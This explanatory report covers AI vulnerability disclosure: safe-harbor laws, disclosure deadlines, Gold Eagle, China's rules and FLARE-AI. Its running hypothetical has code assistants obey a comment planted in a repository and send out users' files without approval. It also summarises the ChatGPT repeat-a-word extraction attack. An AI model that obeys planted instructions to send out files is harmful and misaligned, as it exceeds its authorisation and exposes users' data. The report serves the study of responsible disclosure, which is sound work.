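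The British government's AI Security Institute lost access to some frontier models when the Trump administration blocked testing by bodies outside the United States. It has since resumed work on models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

### Portugal and other national safe harbors

The EU has no common safe harbor for people who test without permission, so their protection depends on national law. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 through Decree-Law 125/2025. Computer Weekly's *UK lagging on legal protections for cyber pros* (2026) summarizes the main conditions for protection. Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They can't install malware or flood a system with traffic, and they must delete any data they obtained within 10 days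 after the owner fixes the flaw. They also can't seek financial gain beyond their normal professional pay, which could make bounty hunters hesitate.

| | Portugal's law | British plan reported in May 2026 | CyberUp's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Anyone who meets the conditions | British nationals with a set accreditation | Professionals who meet four principles, including competence |
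| Permitted work | Finding flaws by proportionate means | Scanning only | Work whose benefits outweigh its harms |
| After finding a flaw | Report it immediately | Stop testing | Keep risks as low as reasonably possible |
| Legal effect | The act isn't punishable | Defense in court | Defense in court |

Portugal's conditions are easier to check than CyberUp's. A researcher can tell in advance whether her work will involve installing malware, but only a court can tell her whether its benefits outweighed its harms. Fixed conditions also have gaps. Portugal's law protects people who look for vulnerabilities they didn't create, so it seems not to cover poisoning a live product's training data to see whether the attack works.

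CyberUp also counts Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Malta and the United States among the places that protect researchers. The protection varies widely. In the United States it is mainly a policy for federal prosecutors, which a new administration could withdraw. Belgium wrote its protection into law, but researchers who rely on it need the national cybersecurity center's consent before they publish.

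### The planted comment in Europe

The academic in the running example would be safest in Portugal, because she wanted to find a flaw, she used her own files, and the flaw was in the assistants, not in the comment she wrote. If a stranger opened her public repository and his assistant sent real documents to her, she could cite the rules on reporting and deletion, though she would have to explain why her test needed to reach strangers. Portuguese criminal law wouldn't stop the three companies from closing her accounts.

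Her tests on her own machine would probably be lawful in Britain too, but the public repository would be riskier there than in Portugal. A prosecutor could argue that she wrote an instruction to take files from any computer whose assistant obeyed it. The defense reported in May wouldn't help her, because planting an instruction isn't scanning and she probably lacks the accreditation.

A researcher who studies how attackers can turn AI assistants against their users could apply to a signatory of the EU code for access as an independent evaluator. If accepted, she would be covered by the code's promise against retaliation. Her subject might count against her, though, because the code's provisions on cyberattacks concern models that help attackers.

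European law could help her more with reporting. Under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, each member state has a response team that mediates between people who find flaws and manufacturers. It can keep the finder anonymous, and it can negotiate a publication date when a flaw affects several companies. She could send it one report and ask it to deal with all three companies. None of them would have to notify the authorities about her experiment, but if a thief later copied her comment and used it to steal a customer's files, the maker of that customer's assistant would have to warn them within 24 hours.

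## Disclosure deadlines, government clearinghouses and open publication

A European response team could negotiate a publication date for the academic's planted-comment attack, but she and the three companies would still have to agree on how long to wait and how much to reveal. In November 2026, Anthropic and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, shortened their disclosure deadlines because AI models had made such flaws harder to keep secret. Both set their rules on the assumption that a vendor can protect its users within weeks. But many model flaws have no quick fix, which can be a reason to publish sooner or to reveal less.

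### Why security researchers publish attacks

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the case for openness to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A combination lock meets this standard because a thief who studies its published drawings still lacks the combination. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because it can give the owner false confidence and keeps out people who would have noticed mistakes.

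Security researchers apply similar reasoning to papers that describe attacks. Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until someone else finds it. Publication puts pressure on the owner to fix the flaw and shows other designers what to avoid. Researchers also expect such a paper to offer defenses or some wider insight, and they generally prefer to warn the owner privately first rather than practice "full disclosure", which means publishing everything at once.

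Some of the AI cases support this argument. Because other researchers had published the technique, Nguyen and colleagues could show that many supposedly successful jailbreaks had only translated the question. Cursor changed how its editor runs Git only after Mindgard published its finding.

Google Project Zero (2019) explained that it set deadlines because it was concerned about how long patches took. Between February 2015 and July 2019, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The team published the other 60 without a patch. Vendors usually met the deadline, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much it sped up their fixes.

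### Why a language model is not a combination lock

The best reply to Hall and colleagues is that a jailbreak is harder to fix than a leaked lock combination, which the owner can change in a minute. A jailbreak works by wording alone, so anyone can paste it in once it is public. The developer may need to retrain a classifier to stop it, and slightly different wording may still work. People who run downloaded models are in a worse position because the developer can't update their copies. Publication can therefore give attackers a working method without producing the repair that is supposed to justify it.

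Hall and colleagues write about AI transparency in general, not jailbreaks, and they acknowledge that AI raises problems that other security-critical systems don't.

This reply is a strong reason to withhold a ready-made prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, but a weaker reason to hide the existence of a flaw. Customers have more need to know about a flaw if the company can't repair it. For example, a developer who knows that code assistants obey planted comments can open unfamiliar projects on a machine that holds no private files. Waiting 90 days for a repair that won't be made would only delay that precaution.

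Researchers can reduce the conflict by publishing the kind of attack, the affected products and the success rate, while giving the exact prompts only to people who need to check them. This makes the attack harder to copy but also makes the result harder to check. Other scientists would have to ask the researchers for the prompts, and a company that disputed the success rate could argue that nobody else had reproduced it.

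### The ChatGPT extraction attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) followed the usual disclosure timetable for software flaws, although a patch could not fully remove the flaw they had found. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* describes how they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it memorized during training. The researchers confirmed the memorization by searching for long exact matches in a huge collection of web text. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. Some of the output included real people's contact details.

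The researchers discovered the attack on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30 and published 90 days later, on November 28. OpenAI's customers therefore had no public warning for about four and a half months after the discovery. The researchers also sent drafts to the developers of the other models they had studied.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish between blocking the exploit and fixing the vulnerability. A company can easily block requests to repeat a word forever. A few days after publication, 404 Media found that ChatGPT was warning users that such requests might violate its terms. But the model had still memorized training text, which another prompt might extract. The 90-day disclosure period gave OpenAI time to deal with one exploit but was far too short to solve memorization, and waiting for a solution would have kept the finding secret for years.

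### Shorter deadlines for ordinary software

ISO/IEC 29147:2018, the main international standard on vulnerability disclosure, covers how vendors should receive vulnerability reports and publish advisories. It sets no general deadline for how long finders should wait before publishing, and finders have set their own.

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which applied until November 2026, gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor met that deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. For example, a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77.

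Under its simpler new rule, Google Project Zero publishes the details of a bug 90 days after reporting it, with no extra month, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The limit falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. In an earlier change, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would name the vendor and product about a week after each report, so customers would know that a flaw existed long before anyone published how to exploit it.

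Project Zero's reasons all concern language models. Attackers can use these models to find the same flaw during the waiting period and to turn a patch into a working attack almost immediately. The team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over each one.

Keeping a flaw secret works less well when somebody else is likely to find it. If the chance of that is 2% each month, the chance over three months is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%, and secrecy works well. If the monthly chance is 20%, the three-month chance is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. These percentages are invented, and Project Zero's argument depends on the real monthly chance having risen a great deal.

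But publication raises the chance that attackers know about the flaw to 100%. If a vendor needs 90 days to fix a flaw regardless of the deadline, publishing it on day 30 gives every attacker 60 days to exploit it before it is patched. A shorter deadline helps only if it makes vendors fix flaws faster or if users can protect themselves without a patch. Vendors made a similar objection when Project Zero consulted them. They also warned that a harsh deadline could push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, and that vendors that couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change.

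Anthropic is moving to faster disclosure of the flaws it finds in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to those it reports on or after January 1, 2027. The company aims to publish details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once there is a patch, if sooner. A vendor that is making progress can get another 14 days. Anthropic generally holds back the full technical details for 30 days after a patch. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, it allows seven days, with a possible seven more.

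Project Zero ignores severity when setting disclosure deadlines, while Anthropic sets a shorter limit for serious flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* quotes the Project Zero team as arguing that severity affects a flaw's impact but not the chance that attackers will discover it. That is true, but the expected harm depends on both the impact and the chance of discovery. Anthropic's shorter limit makes sense if it speeds up repairs, but is dangerous if repairs take just as long.

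Repairs may not keep up. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by November 2, 2026, and knew of patches for only 629, about one in eight. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling the company, but the share is still far below Project Zero's 97% in 2019. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that they will eventually "burn out and give up".

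Anthropic hasn't always kept to its existing 90-day limit either. In June, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted ten findings that had passed the limit without appearing on Anthropic's public list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for overdue flaws of high or critical severity. The extension was probably kind to the maintainers, but it suggests that a finder with thousands of reports can't enforce a short deadline without exposing many users.

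By contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left disclosure timelines open-ended by default for flaws OpenAI finds in other companies' products, because OpenAI expected its models to find more complex flaws that would take longer to repair. The company kept the right to publish when it thought the public interest required it.

### Different rules for incoming reports

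Anthropic's 30-day rule doesn't generally apply to flaws that outsiders find in Claude. Outsiders need Anthropic's written confirmation before they publish, although the company also states in its bounty rules that it fully supports their right to do so. A researcher who reports a flaw to Anthropic therefore has no publication date, while a maintainer who receives a report from Anthropic knows roughly when the details will come out. Anthropic could defend this difference for model flaws, which take longer to fix, but that argument is much weaker for the ordinary software flaws in its infrastructure and code that the same bounty covers.

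Under *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish reports submitted to its main bounty program on or after December 1, 2026 that earn at least $10,000. Google waits at least 30 days after the fix and lets finders propose edits or remain anonymous. The rule gives researchers useful examples, but it leaves out findings that earn less than $10,000 and those that Google never fixes.

In recent calls for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference in the field, has treated warning the vendor 45 to 90 days before publication as consistent with authors' ethical obligations. It reserves longer delays for exceptional situations. Authors can submit a paper before they warn the vendor, so a few reviewers may learn of an attack before the vendor does. Authors must still explain in the paper what they have done or plan to do about disclosure.

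The conference's rule gives the academic a good reason to refuse if a company asks her to wait a year. But it doesn't override the terms of a bounty, so she could follow the rule and still lose the company's promise not to sue.

### Transluce's distinction between flaws

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a security vulnerability in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) as a reproducible flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that malicious actors could soon exploit to cause concrete harm, and that has a specific and feasible technical fix. The definition generally covers traditional software vulnerabilities and the most serious safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, but it can agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw.

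Most problems with a model's behavior, such as flattery, deception and hate speech, fall into a separate category called behavioral flaws. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these before publishing. It considers whether the developer is likely to fix the problem in a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or only keep customers from choosing a safer product. For example, if a chatbot encourages a teenager's eating disorder, early publication helps parents more than it helps attackers.

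The condition about a feasible fix addresses part of the dispute over publication, because the usual reason for giving a company time no longer applies when it cannot repair the flaw. Transluce still makes an exception for information that would mainly help malicious people, especially when nobody can patch the system. It may also withhold some attack prompts so that it can later test whether a fix works. A developer that has seen every prompt could block only those prompts and leave the broader weakness in place.

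The academic's finding falls into both categories. The missing approval check looks like a security vulnerability, and the model's tendency to follow strange comments may be an unsolved scientific problem. Under Transluce's policy, she could give the companies up to 60 days to add the check and then publish both parts, since the tendency is harder to exploit once the check is in place.

Transluce may also refuse to give advance notice to a developer that has retaliated against researchers or has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor. This gives companies a reason to adopt such a policy, but their users would also be harmed if an attack became public before it was fixed.

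### What Gold Eagle does with a report

Gold Eagle is the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 required agencies to form. The White House (2026) announced it in July. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) manage it, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firm briefings. The order also gives the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director a role in setting it up.

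The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, mainly handles software vulnerabilities that AI tools find. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, a platform where coordinators, finders and vendors can work on a flaw together. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built VINCE, and CISA launched a successor, VINCE-NT, on September 17, 2026. According to CERT/CC, the institute's coordination center, CISA has accepted reports only through the new platform since November 17.

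Early descriptions of Gold Eagle differ on who could use it. The law firm McDonald Hopkins told clients in *Gold Eagle Initiative* that Gold Eagle was not open to the public. Another firm, Steptoe, wrote that anyone could report through VINCE, even anonymously, and that the reports then went to Gold Eagle. Both could be right, because the public could submit reports through VINCE while only selected organizations used Gold Eagle directly. In its guidance, CISA tells people with traditional vulnerability reports to keep using VINCE.

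VINCE-NT is the natural route for the academic because she found a flaw in AI tools, while Gold Eagle is meant to process flaws that AI tools find. Federal law, as quoted in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, defines a security vulnerability as an attribute of hardware, software or a process that could help defeat a security control. A flaw that lets an assistant send out files without approval fits this definition well. A jailbreak fits only if a model's refusals or safety classifier count as a security control, which the definition doesn't settle.

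The White House order doesn't stop participants from publishing, and participation is voluntary. CISA's existing disclosure program continues alongside the clearinghouse. CERT/CC's *For Reporters* explains that the center can publish a note about a flaw even if the vendor doesn't respond. CERT/CC's default disclosure deadline has long been 45 days. A company that joins Gold Eagle might still sign a confidentiality agreement, but the government has not published standard terms, so it is unclear whether one is required.

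Companies also have to consider liability. A 2015 law protects them when they share certain threat information with the government. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* noted in July that Congress had authorized these protections only through September 30, 2026. Because the protections apply to sharing information, they would not shield the academic from a claim about how she ran her tests, even if Congress renewed them.

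Gold Eagle could save maintainers a lot of time by merging 20 reports of one flaw, but it can't write their patches. One critic in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* notes that federal agencies already miss mandatory repair deadlines for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Collecting unpatched flaws in one place also carries the risk that critics saw in the EU's reporting duty, but with Gold Eagle, a researcher who distrusts the government can go directly to the vendor.

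### China's control over publication

China's *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, which three agencies issued in July 2021, took effect that September. They require a company that learns of a vulnerability in its hardware or software to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Unlike the EU's 24-hour reporting duty, this requirement also covers vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited.

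Article 9 bars researchers from publishing a vulnerability before the maker has provided a fix. A researcher who thinks earlier publication is necessary must assess the matter with the maker and report to the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which evaluate the case before publication. Researchers may not exaggerate the danger or release tools made specifically for exploiting vulnerabilities, and they must publish a fix or precautions at the same time as the vulnerability. They also may not give unpublished vulnerabilities to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker.

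These restrictions can prevent harm, since publishing an exploit before a patch can hurt many people. The two-day rule also lets the government warn operators of important systems. But a slow vendor faces no deadline, and if it never provides a fix, the researcher needs officials' agreement to warn anyone. For a jailbreak that no company knows how to fix, a ban on publishing before a patch could be permanent. The provisions also forbid publishing details of vulnerabilities in systems that network operators are using. This might cover a hosted model, though the text doesn't mention AI models.

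The ban on sharing with foreigners would make international research difficult. A scientist in Beijing could report a flaw in Claude Code to Anthropic but apparently could not discuss it with a co-author in Zurich or send it to CERT/CC before publication.

The best-known enforcement case involves Log4Shell. In November 2021, an Alibaba employee followed the usual practice of reporting the flaw first to the software's maker, the Apache Software Foundation. Chinese media reported the following month that the industry ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry. A Chinese researcher could reasonably conclude that telling only the maker is risky, even though the two-day duty applies to companies that provide the product.

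Foreign critics also fear that Chinese intelligence agencies use the reports. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand*, traced how the ministry shares them with bodies connected to China's Ministry of State Security. American agencies could misuse reports too, but researchers in the United States can refuse to submit them and can publish without asking the government for permission.

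### One form for many recipients

A researcher who wants to warn several companies quickly still has to find the right form for each. FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2026, would let the researcher submit a single report instead. It resembles the coordination center that Longpre and others proposed a year earlier, but it would send reports through existing organizations rather than replace them.

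The finder first selects the kind of problem she found, and the form then shows only the relevant questions. It has between 17 and 30 fields, six of them required. She can download the finished report and send it herself, or have the system send a standardized version to several developers, coordinators and public databases. Unlike most bounties, the form accepts any flaw, including biased or harmful behavior that isn't a security problem. One section has advice for people whose evidence might itself be illegal, such as sexual images of children.

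Longpre and colleagues refined the design with 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tried it by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. A report that names only "Claude" could refer to any of several models, reached through a website, an API or another company's code assistant. A standard form can collect these details at the start and avoid lengthy follow-up by email.

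The system would also make anonymous reporting easier. Only 3 of the 12 existing systems in the survey allowed it. Anonymity matters to someone who fears that her report proves she broke the terms of service, but a company could still match the prompts in an anonymous report to an account in its logs.

FLARE-AI doesn't require recipients to act, and it sets no date for publication. Like the coordination center, it would make leaks more likely by sharing reports widely. A finder could reduce this risk by sending the developers the full prompt but giving the public databases only a description until the agreed date.

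### The planted comment on three timetables

Suppose the academic reports her finding to all three companies on December 7, 2026. On January 15, 2027, company A's assistant starts asking for approval before it sends files, and company B's does the same on March 30. Company C never replies. A fourth company, D, makes an assistant with the same weakness, but she hasn't tested it. For the Chinese column, suppose also that she works in China and that the Chinese provisions apply to all four companies.

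| Who learns of the flaw | Project Zero's current rule | Transluce's policy | China's 2021 provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies A, B and C | December 7 | December 7 | December 7 |
| The government | On publication, unless someone reports it | On publication, unless someone reports it | By December 9 |
| Company D | March 7, unless she warns it earlier | As early as December 7 | When she or the government warns it |
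| Users of A | March 7, 51 days after the fix | By February 5, unless she agrees to wait | January 15 at the earliest |
| Users of B | March 7, 23 days before the fix | By February 5, or later by agreement | March 30 at the earliest |
| Users of C | March 7, with no fix | By February 5 | No date without official involvement |
| Other scientists | March 7 | By February 5 | Possibly never for C |

Company B is the clearest example of the harm a deadline can cause. Under Project Zero's rule, attackers would have 23 days to use the published method against B's unprotected product. Under Transluce's policy, the researcher could wait for B because it is working on a fix, but C's users would then be uninformed for longer. She could warn them on February 5 without naming B or publishing the comment, though an attacker who read the warning would probably try the same trick on every assistant.

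A 30-day limit would expire on January 6, nine days before even company A had its fix. It would be reasonable if the companies could add an approval check within a month. If they couldn't, she would do better to publish advice for users on that date and keep the working comment private until March.
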